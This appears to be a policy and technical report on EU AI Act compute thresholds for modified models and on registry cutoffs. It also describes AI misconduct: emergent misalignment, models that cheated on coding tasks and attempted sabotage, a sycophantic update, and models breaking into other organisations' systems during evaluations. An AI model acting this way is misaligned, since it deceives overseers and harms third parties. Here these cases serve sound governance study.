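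If the original model learned from 10 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on another 3.3 trillion to reach the limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because a fixed one would have treated modifiers of large and small models unequally. Training on the same amount of data takes more compute with a larger model.

The Commission set the threshold at one-third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. It also expects the modifier to have used enough new data to raise copyright questions. In the Commission's view, the developer of a model with systemic risk could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change that risk. The Commission cites no measurements of modified models to show that compute predicts change.

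Few modifications are large enough to meet the one-third criterion. The European Commission acknowledged this in July 2025 and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The AI Office had gone further in April by assuming that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. In its published answers about the guidelines, the Commission tells companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

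The one-third compute criterion and the "significant change" test behind it can give different results. A short fine-tune that strips the safety training from a published model uses far less than 1% of the original compute but may greatly change the systemic risk. Whoever does this could be the provider of a new model under the test, despite falling far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's published answers lean towards the compute criterion, since they describe the exceptional circumstances as "specifically when" a modification uses more than a third of the original compute. But they also say that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, also treats "significant change" as a matter for case-by-case judgement.

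If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The other common misreading is to apply these two limits to every modifier. The artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them directly beneath the one-third rule, as if they applied to everyone.

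The fallback is usually stricter than a third of the model's actual training compute, because most models with systemic risk took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It can also be looser, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. If such a model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of that would be 1.7 × 10²⁴, about half the fallback.

A developer can therefore spare the companies that license its models some trouble by telling them each model's training compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that providers and licensees address the shift of responsibility in their contracts, which would be a sensible place to include the figure.

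It isn't always obvious who modified a model when a developer sells fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, but the training runs on the developer's computers and the new weights stay on its servers. The Commission would decide case by case which of the two had modified the model, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer can use the new weights but can't copy them, so the fine-tune probably counts as the developer's own work. A customer who downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines is a downstream modifier. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later answers from the AI Office also make responsibility depend on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the resulting system.

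A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

### What counts as training compute

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This cumulative count applies to the example family.

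| Counts towards the cumulative total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All training that updates the model's weights | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training the weights that go into a merge | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| Training any existing weights from which the model starts | Evaluations and red-teaming |
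| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

The same logic probably covers reinforcement learning, although the Commission gives no example of it. The model learns from attempts it generated itself, and this data isn't public, so the compute used to generate every attempt, including failed ones, should count.

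For distillation, the rule counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters in use generates 5 trillion tokens of such text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher uses 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's total is 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three quarters of it from generating the text.

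The student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher were the example model, the excluded compute would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the student's total. The student would therefore fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and would not be presumed to have systemic risk on the basis of compute, even though it learned from a model well above the threshold. This matters mainly when the student counts as a separate model, as it would if an outside company had trained it. The duties that apply to the teacher already cover a student within the teacher's lifecycle.

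### Merges and repeated modifications

The Commission's criterion works poorly for merges. Suppose the example developer publishes its pretrained model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and two other companies each train a copy with a further 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fourth company averages the three sets of weights. If the model has a trillion parameters, the averaging takes a few trillion operations, less than a trillionth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would make the fourth company a provider.

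The provider could also count the compute used to train the two copies, which is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of the original model's training compute. That is over the one-third limit. The Commission requires a provider to include the training behind merged weights in the finished model's cumulative total, but it doesn't say whether this training is also compute "used for the modification". The narrow reading, which counts only the merge itself, fits those words better, but the broad reading, which includes the training, fits the rule's purpose better because the merge's effect on the model depends on what the two copies learned, even if combining them takes little compute.

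The Commission also does not say whether successive modifications should be added together. A company might train the example model further in three rounds of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a year. Each round uses 15% of the original training compute, which is below one third, but together they use 45%. The criterion refers to "the modification" in the singular, which a company could read as applying to each round separately, but that reading would let anyone avoid the rule by splitting up the work. The Commission's argument about foresight is also a reason to add the rounds together, because the original developer is no better able to foresee the effect of three smaller changes than of one large one.

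The rule is harder to apply when different companies carry out the rounds of further training. Suppose one company adds 25% of the original model's training compute and passes the weights to another, which adds the same amount. Neither has exceeded one-third, so the original developer is still the only provider, even though the resulting model has had 50% more training than the original. Adding the rounds together would presumably make the second company responsible for training it had not done.

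The April draft had a safeguard against one version of this problem, in which an outside company's training pushes a model over 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. If the original model had used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modifier added 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵. Under the draft, the modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, as long as it knew or should have known the original figure. The final text keeps only the one-third criterion. Because the modifier added only 17% of the original compute, it would not count as a provider under that criterion, and nobody would have been required to assess the model for systemic risk. The Commission could still act by designating the model, or by arguing that the risk had changed significantly.

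### One modification under five rules

How the one-third rule applies to the example family's reinforcement learning depends heavily on who does the training and what they know. Suppose the developer licenses its pretrained weights to an outside company, which does the same training with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Who modifies the model | Limit in FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text, original compute known | Outside company | 2 × 10²⁵ | Below the limit: not a provider |
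| Final text, original compute unknown | Outside company | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Above the limit: provider of a model with systemic risk |
| April draft | Outside company | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Above the limit: provider of a model with systemic risk |
| April draft | Original developer | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Above the limit: distinct model |
| Final text | Original developer | None | Same model |

The first two rows describe identical weights. The outside company avoids the duties if it knows that the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and takes them on if it doesn't know this. This makes sense as a rule of evidence, because the Commission needs some number to work with, but not as a way of deciding which models are new, because the change to the model is the same either way.

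The percentage also depends on which version of the model the company modifies. If the company licensed the finished model, which includes the developer's reinforcement learning, the original would have taken 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the same modification would be 20% of that.

### The margin of error

Even a company that knows the original figure knows it only approximately. The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute, as long as the provider believes that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. One method is the formula with parameters and tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

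training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves. In one example, the Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 35 days to complete the modification in the example. At 35% utilisation, the same chips would perform only 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 35 days, 30% less than at 50% utilisation.

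If both figures are off by as much as the permitted error allows, the modification could have used anywhere from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 1.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the original model anywhere from 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵. The true ratio could then be as low as 13% (1.05 ÷ 7.8) or as high as 46% (1.95 ÷ 4.2), so when the reported ratio is 25%, the true one could be above or below one-third.

The true ratio can be anywhere from 0.54 times (0.7 ÷ 1.3) to 1.86 times (1.3 ÷ 0.7) the reported one. A modifier is therefore certain to be below a third only if it reports a ratio under 18%, and certain to be above only if it reports one over 62%.

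The estimated ratio is furthest off when the errors in the two compute figures point in opposite directions. When the same engineers estimate both figures with the same method, much of the error cancels. For example, overstating utilisation by the same factor in both still gives the right ratio. But under this rule the figures come from two different companies, which may have used different methods. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and a modifier near the one-third threshold should ask the original developer for that documentation.

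### Legal force and later changes

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. However, the Commission is the sole enforcer of these duties and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

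CADE reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and that it expects to use its formal powers when voluntary discussions fall short. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026.

The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current, though the Commission has promised to review them whenever experience makes it necessary. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to April and July 2026, but describes the same 10²³ criterion. The 2026 dates look like a mistake, because the Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Employees who cite the guidelines by paragraph should use the Commission's download, because at least one press copy has cross-references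 that lead to the wrong paragraphs.

### Using the guidance in an internal registry

The Commission's "model" corresponds to the family entry in a layered registry. A company that recorded only families would satisfy the definition but would struggle to carry out the duties that come with it. Providers must keep a model's technical documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle, so someone has to notice when a new version makes it out of date. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate those risks continuously, with more thorough work before key decisions. The Commission does not prescribe how finely a company should record its versions, though the EU's Code of Practice has some rules on when a changed version needs a new assessment.

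The AI Office may also ask for details below the family level. It has told companies that do not follow the code to expect more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's entire lifecycle. To answer such a request, a company would need more than a single registry entry for the example family. Linked file records could list every modification with its date and parent.

The Commission also considers an unreleased model to be on the market when the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Version entries should therefore state what the company uses each internal model for.

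Compute still matters to the original developer in one respect, because it determines when a model family crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the family starts below the threshold, but a later round of reinforcement learning with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this will happen. To anticipate this, the developer has to add up the compute along the lineage, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The simplest way is to record, for each training run, its compute, the estimation method, the likely error, and the compute spent on generating data.

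The one-third rule becomes relevant to a frontier company when it builds on weights that someone else trained, for instance by fine-tuning another company's published model for a narrow task. The company is then the downstream modifier, and the rule determines whether it becomes the provider. The family entry for an imported model should record who trained it, how much compute the original training took, the source of that figure, and a running total of the compute the company has since used to train it. The company can then check its total against the threshold whether or not the Commission decides that successive modifications count together.

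## Checking whether training compute predicts how much a model has changed

Training compute predicts fairly well how capable a freshly pretrained model will be, but it is much worse at predicting how much the model will change with further training. The one-third rule relies on compute to predict that change, as does any registry that opens a new entry at a certain amount of compute.

### Why regulators count compute

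In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best first filter for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. Developers know the figure before training starts, because they have to plan and pay for thousands of chips. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to manipulate, because cutting compute usually produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a single benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

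Most of this applies inside a company too. A registry keeper who sees a large run on the schedule can open an entry before the first checkpoint exists. Two teams can also agree more easily on how many hours the chips ran than on whether a new version is really different.

Training compute correlates with risk in three steps. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to choose which models to examine, and rely mostly on evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs.

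They would count only pretraining compute, for three reasons. The scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and loss, describe pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. And developers fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring and reporting every version would be extremely burdensome.

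The first reason still holds. The second applied to the models of 2024, before large-scale reinforcement learning. The third applies well to regulators but only weakly to a developer's own registry, because training software can automatically log the compute of every run.

Heim and Koessler accept that later training can greatly improve a model. They suggest repeating capability evaluations on improved versions periodically, and whenever a version amounts to a new model family. Versions within the example family can't meet the second condition, so they would be re-evaluated only periodically. A big change just after a scheduled evaluation could go unexamined until the next one.

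### The 15% proposal

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) worried that a developer could pretrain a model to just below a legal threshold, then continue general training and call it fine-tuning. They were writing about the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They proposed counting fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it is extensive enough to give the model new general capabilities, and they looked for the smallest improvement that anyone could reliably detect.

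They took their numbers from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In its scaling law, test loss falls slowly as compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.15)

The loss figures vary by about 1% by chance, so a fall of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that the model has improved. The increase in compute that gives a 2% fall is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

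or 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%. They would add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, a question the Commission leaves open.

Under the same formula, adding 25% to the pretraining compute, as the example family's reinforcement learning did, lowers loss by 3.3%. Adding one-third lowers it by 4.2%, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 10%. The curve is smooth, so loss doesn't drop suddenly at an increase of 15% or one-third. The 15% threshold is where an improvement can be distinguished from noise.

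The formula has two problems as a way to detect new capabilities. First, it describes models pretrained from scratch, where more compute goes into a bigger model as well as more data. Fine-tuning keeps the model the same size and often uses very different data. Second, a 2% fall in loss may be statistically significant without giving the model any new ability. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

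### Large changes from little compute

The best-known early evidence that small amounts of later training can matter a lot comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results for techniques such as fine-tuning a model to use a search engine, and asked how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

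compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match it.

For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools such as a calculator. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Fine-tuning with about 0.1% of the original compute therefore improved the model's results on these tests as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have. Most of the techniques had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

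Some gains were very narrow. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tasks. The fine-tuning took about 0.31% of the original compute, roughly a hundredth of the one-third rule's threshold. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many benchmarks without any training, so a registry of weights would have nothing new to record.

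Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, concluded that there wasn't enough data to project the gains forward, and also described problems with the compute-equivalent measure itself. The exact multiples are best read as historical figures, but the general finding has held for later models.

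DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a large change from relatively little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made this reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to its existing model DeepSeek-V3. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company reported that this training took about 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. That is about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3, which took about 2.79 million hours on the same type of chip, nearly all of it for pretraining, and cost about $5.6 million. The first stage of R1's training alone, which produced a model called R1-Zero, raised the score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

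These figures exclude research and failed experiments. They also measure chip-hours rather than FLOP, and reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently, so the share in FLOP may be even lower. By either measure, R1 falls below both the 15% and one-third thresholds, although few people would want to record V3 and R1 as the same version.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a compute rule has missed an important change. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, a model with freely downloadable weights. The final training run took three weeks and, by the paper's estimate, cost less than $450,000. The average score across the paper's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. Scores on long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3, while coding scores fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The company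 chose and ran these tests itself.

The retraining seems to have changed the model a lot. It was cheap by the standards of frontier companies, but it may have used a lot of compute compared with the original training. The company never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. If all of them ran for three weeks at half their peak speed, they performed about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3.5-397B uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the retraining would have added about 80%. If it was pretrained on 40 trillion tokens, the retraining would have added about 20%.

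Chen and colleagues also report results for Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model that researchers retrained to change its values. Its average score was 73.6, almost the same as the original's, but this average hid large changes in individual scores. Political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, and robustness fell from 66.7 to 42.2.

### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the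 time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

The control experiments suggest that the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model did not become misaligned, even though the code was the same. The outcome apparently depended on the intention that the examples implied, while the amount of compute was the same in both cases.

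If each example had 500 tokens, the dataset had 3 million tokens. That is 0.00003% of the pretraining data for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Reaching the one-third threshold would take about a million times as much data.

Later work has reproduced the effect. Betley and colleagues also found it, at a lower rate, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with public weights. The version of their paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports 40% with other datasets, such as bad medical advice. It also reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with an adapter of the smallest possible kind. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the effect, so a rule based on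 training compute would miss both the original change and its reversal.

A developer could also cause the effect without meaning to. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more broadly misaligned and attempted sabotage in some tests. Small fine-tunes can also remove a model's safeguards.

### Large amounts of compute that change little

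Training compute can also overstate how much a model has changed. In the simplest case, engineers find a fault a week into a run and return to an earlier checkpoint, so they have used a week of compute but the weights they keep are unchanged. The Commission's cumulative count also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data that is later discarded. A developer who discards 90% of the samples therefore uses ten times as much generation compute as one who keeps them all and ends up with the same amount of training data, though the selected data may be better.

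Successful training can also have small effects. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, which let them repeat the entire training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles.

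In every run in the study, reinforcement learning increased how often a model solves a puzzle in a single attempt. A second measure, how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, is closer to what the model is able to do at all. For the larger models, this measure hardly changed, and in some cases it fell slightly. More pretraining was often a better use of the same compute.

Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do, though on hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before. Reliability matters because an unattended agent that succeeds every time is more useful, and potentially more dangerous, than one that succeeds once in 16 attempts. But an evaluator who gives a model many attempts at a dangerous task might find little difference between the versions before and after reinforcement learning.

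Shen and colleagues also found that, over the range they studied, performance rises by a fixed amount each time the compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold:

improvement = B × log₁₀(C₂ ÷ C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the compute before and after, and B depends on the pretrained model. Suppose this held for the example family. Increasing its reinforcement learning from 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would give an improvement of B. Extending it further to 2.1 × 10²⁵, which takes it past one-third of the pretraining compute, would add only 0.15 × B. A compute rule at one-third would respond to the second, much smaller change and ignore the first.

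These small chess models are very different from frontier models, but the researchers found a similar pattern in the one language model they trained on mathematics, which had 1 billion parameters. Compute may also come to matter less. MIT IDE (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson in which the returns to additional compute shrink substantially over time. If they are right, a fixed percentage of extra compute will change future models less than it changes current ones.

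### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Whether a one-third threshold would apply to most frontier models depends on how much compute developers now use after pretraining. Estimates can be confusing because some give this as a share of total compute and others as a percentage of pretraining compute. If a developer uses one-third as much compute after pretraining as during it, that is a quarter of the total.

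Published figures for post-training compute vary widely. Heim and Koessler (2024) put it at about 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 5%. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Taken literally, that means about 100% of pretraining compute, three times the threshold, but xAI gave no FLOP figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes pretraining as "highly" compute-intensive and post-training as "moderately" so.

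Shen and colleagues give some reason to expect reinforcement learning's share of compute to grow. They worked out how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning to solve the most puzzles in one attempt. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones, which is nearly half as much compute as everything else combined. More pretraining helps most until the pretrained model is strong, after which more of the budget should go to reinforcement learning.

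A frontier developer can therefore reach the threshold, and at least one says it has gone well past it. It is too early to say that developers often reach it, because they rarely publish how they split their training compute. If reaching it becomes normal, a one-third rule inside a company would flag the main reinforcement learning run of every model family, which everyone there already knows about, and would still miss the small fine-tunes.

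### Other triggers, and how people could avoid them

The alternatives to compute also have problems. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares criteria for deciding which companies should have legal duties after modifying someone else's model. None of the criteria tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and also avoids covering too many companies.

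| Trigger | Main weakness | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Misses cheap changes that raise risk | Stop just below the limit, or restructure training to need less compute |
| Cost | Misses cheap changes that raise risk | Stop just below the limit |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Misses small datasets that raise risk, and changes other than fine-tuning | Stop just below the limit |
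| Type of modification | Ignores the extent of the change and may be too strict | Use a technique that the rule doesn't cover |
| Gain in capability | Needs tests, and nobody knows the result until the training is over | Williams and colleagues list no obvious method |

A developer can know training compute in advance, which Heim and Koessler describe as an advantage, but this also makes it easy for a modifier to stop just below the limit by planning to use 32% instead of 34%. The two resulting models would be nearly identical, but only the one that used 34% would create duties. A modifier can also save compute by starting from a better model or using a stronger teacher. In data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute.

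Employees have less reason than outside companies to keep training runs under the compute limit, since an internal registry imposes no legal duties. But each extra entry creates work, and a team in a hurry may prefer three small runs to one that requires a form. Adding up the compute along the lineage removes the benefit of splitting a run. There is no similar fix for a single run that stops just short of the limit, so it is better to have other reasons for opening an entry as well.

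The type of modification is the most useful of the other triggers. Williams and colleagues consider changes to safety features a relatively good sign of some risks. They propose that a company modifying an already regulated model should have duties if it knowingly makes a significant change to the safeguards, or has other reasons to think it has created an unacceptable risk. They would also consider a compute threshold to catch large gains in capability. It might start at 10% of the amount that brings a model under regulation, which is 10²⁴ FLOP if that amount is the EU's 10²⁵.

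*The regulation of fine-tuning*, published by Hacker and Holweg in December 2025, also proposes pairing a compute threshold with a structured review of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. Both proposals need a person to make a judgement, which is slower to reach and easier to dispute than a compute figure. Aviation regulators have accepted those drawbacks. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a change to an aircraft counts as minor if it doesn't appreciably affect such things as weight, balance or reliability, however much the work cost.

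### Using compute in a registry

In a registry, compute is most useful as a reason to open an entry. A run that uses more than 15% of the pretraining compute is expensive enough that the company should want to know what it produced, even if the model turns out to have changed little. An unnecessary entry at this threshold takes up a few hours of someone's time.

Tracking training compute also helps find files that nobody recorded. The software that schedules jobs on the company's chips already logs who used them and for how long. Staff can compare this log with the registry each week and ask about any training job that has no matching file record. This would easily catch a forgotten reinforcement learning run. It is less reliable for adapters, since someone may train one in a few minutes on a machine outside the main cluster.

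Training compute can't justify leaving a version out of the record or letting it share another version's test results. Suppose the example developer saves its 40 reinforcement learning snapshots at equal intervals, so each adds 3.75 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 8th snapshot, reinforcement learning has used 5% of the pretraining compute, about the proportion used to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1. It doesn't pass 15% until the 25th snapshot, and it never reaches one-third. A record keeper who relied on the 15% threshold would treat the first 24 snapshots as the pretrained model with minor changes, even though the model might have learned to reason long before the 25th.

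The 200 fine-tunes and 1,000 adapters are harder still, because nearly all of them would use well under 1%. Ranking them by compute would put a long, harmless run on customer-service conversations above a short one on insecure code. The file record therefore needs to state what data each run used and what the team was trying to change, and a person should review any run that affects the safeguards, however small. Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping the base version. If a fine-tune behaves badly, staff can then give both models the same prompts to find out whether the base version has the same fault.

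## Setting a capability cutoff and deciding when a changed version needs a new assessment

Training compute is only indirect evidence of what a version can do and doesn't show who is using it, so developers and lawmakers have also set cutoffs based on ability and use. Under a capability cutoff, every version above a certain level of measured or expected ability gets its own entry. If the cutoff is absolute, a version gets an entry once it reaches or comes near a level of ability that the developer considers dangerous. If it is relative, a version gets an entry once it beats the last assessed version by a set margin. Under a use-based cutoff, every version that someone in the company puts to work gets an entry, regardless of its ability. The same cutoffs can be used to decide when a version that has changed since its last assessment needs to be assessed again.

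### Absolute cutoffs

An absolute cutoff needs a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has decided that stronger safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit hackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well.

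An absolute cutoff suits security staff best, because a thief cares whether a set of weights is capable enough to be worth stealing, not whether it is much better than its parent. The cutoff also doesn't depend on which version was tested last.

In practice, developers treat a model as over a capability threshold before they are sure that it is. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only "preliminary evidence" that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it was, making Astra the company's first model at that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, states that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without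 direct evidence. A registry's cutoff should therefore sit some way below the threshold, at the point where developers can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it.

Danger thresholds are also hard to define and tend to change. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. Anthropic admits in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An entry marked "below threshold" in March may refer to a different threshold from one marked the same way in August, so each entry needs to include the policy version as well as the verdict.

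An absolute cutoff can also become unusable as models approach it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). When it could no longer apply the absolute cutoff with confidence, it fell back on a relative one, its earlier promise to report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities".

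The other weakness of an absolute cutoff is that it ignores changes to models that stay well below it. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was probably far below a threshold for weapons or hacking, so a registry that used only this cutoff would have left it out.

### Relative cutoffs

A relative cutoff works at any level of ability, and evaluators can usually apply it with little extra work because the older version's test results already exist. It also keeps the list short. Its margin is arbitrary, though, and the result depends on which older version the developer compares the new one with.

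A developer that always compares a new version with its best existing model will rarely find that the new version exceeds the margin. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thought it unsurprising that Opus 4.8 did not set off the policy's triggers, because the stronger Claude Mythos already existed. This comparison suits a company estimating the worst that any of its models could do, but it suits a registry poorly, because a version can be weaker than the company's best model and still differ greatly from its own parent. Although Opus 4.8 did not set off the triggers, Anthropic still published a 244-page system card for it.

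The comparison also has to be with the last assessed version, rather than the previous version. Suppose the system in Kwon and Casper's example gains half a point on some test from each day's fine-tuning in February, and the margin is 10 points. Comparing each day's weights with the previous day's would never trigger a new assessment, but comparing them with January's would trigger one on 20 February.

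### Use-based cutoffs

A use-based cutoff requires no testing. The registry keeper opens an entry when somebody asks for access to a version or connects it to a tool. Most of the harm an AI model can do also requires somebody to run it.

Developers have begun to use deployment-based triggers alongside capability thresholds. Anthropic's current policy requires its regular risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whatever the model's scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages: research, when OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment); internal deployment, when staff test its alignment and monitor it closely; and external deployment, when they also guard against misuse at scale. Each move to a new stage is a good time to open or update the model's entry.

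The cutoff misses weights that nobody is using, although a thief could run them. It also depends on what counts as use. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The OpenAI model was unreleased, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it was separate from Astra. If evaluations don't count as use, a registry with only this cutoff might have had no entry for that model.

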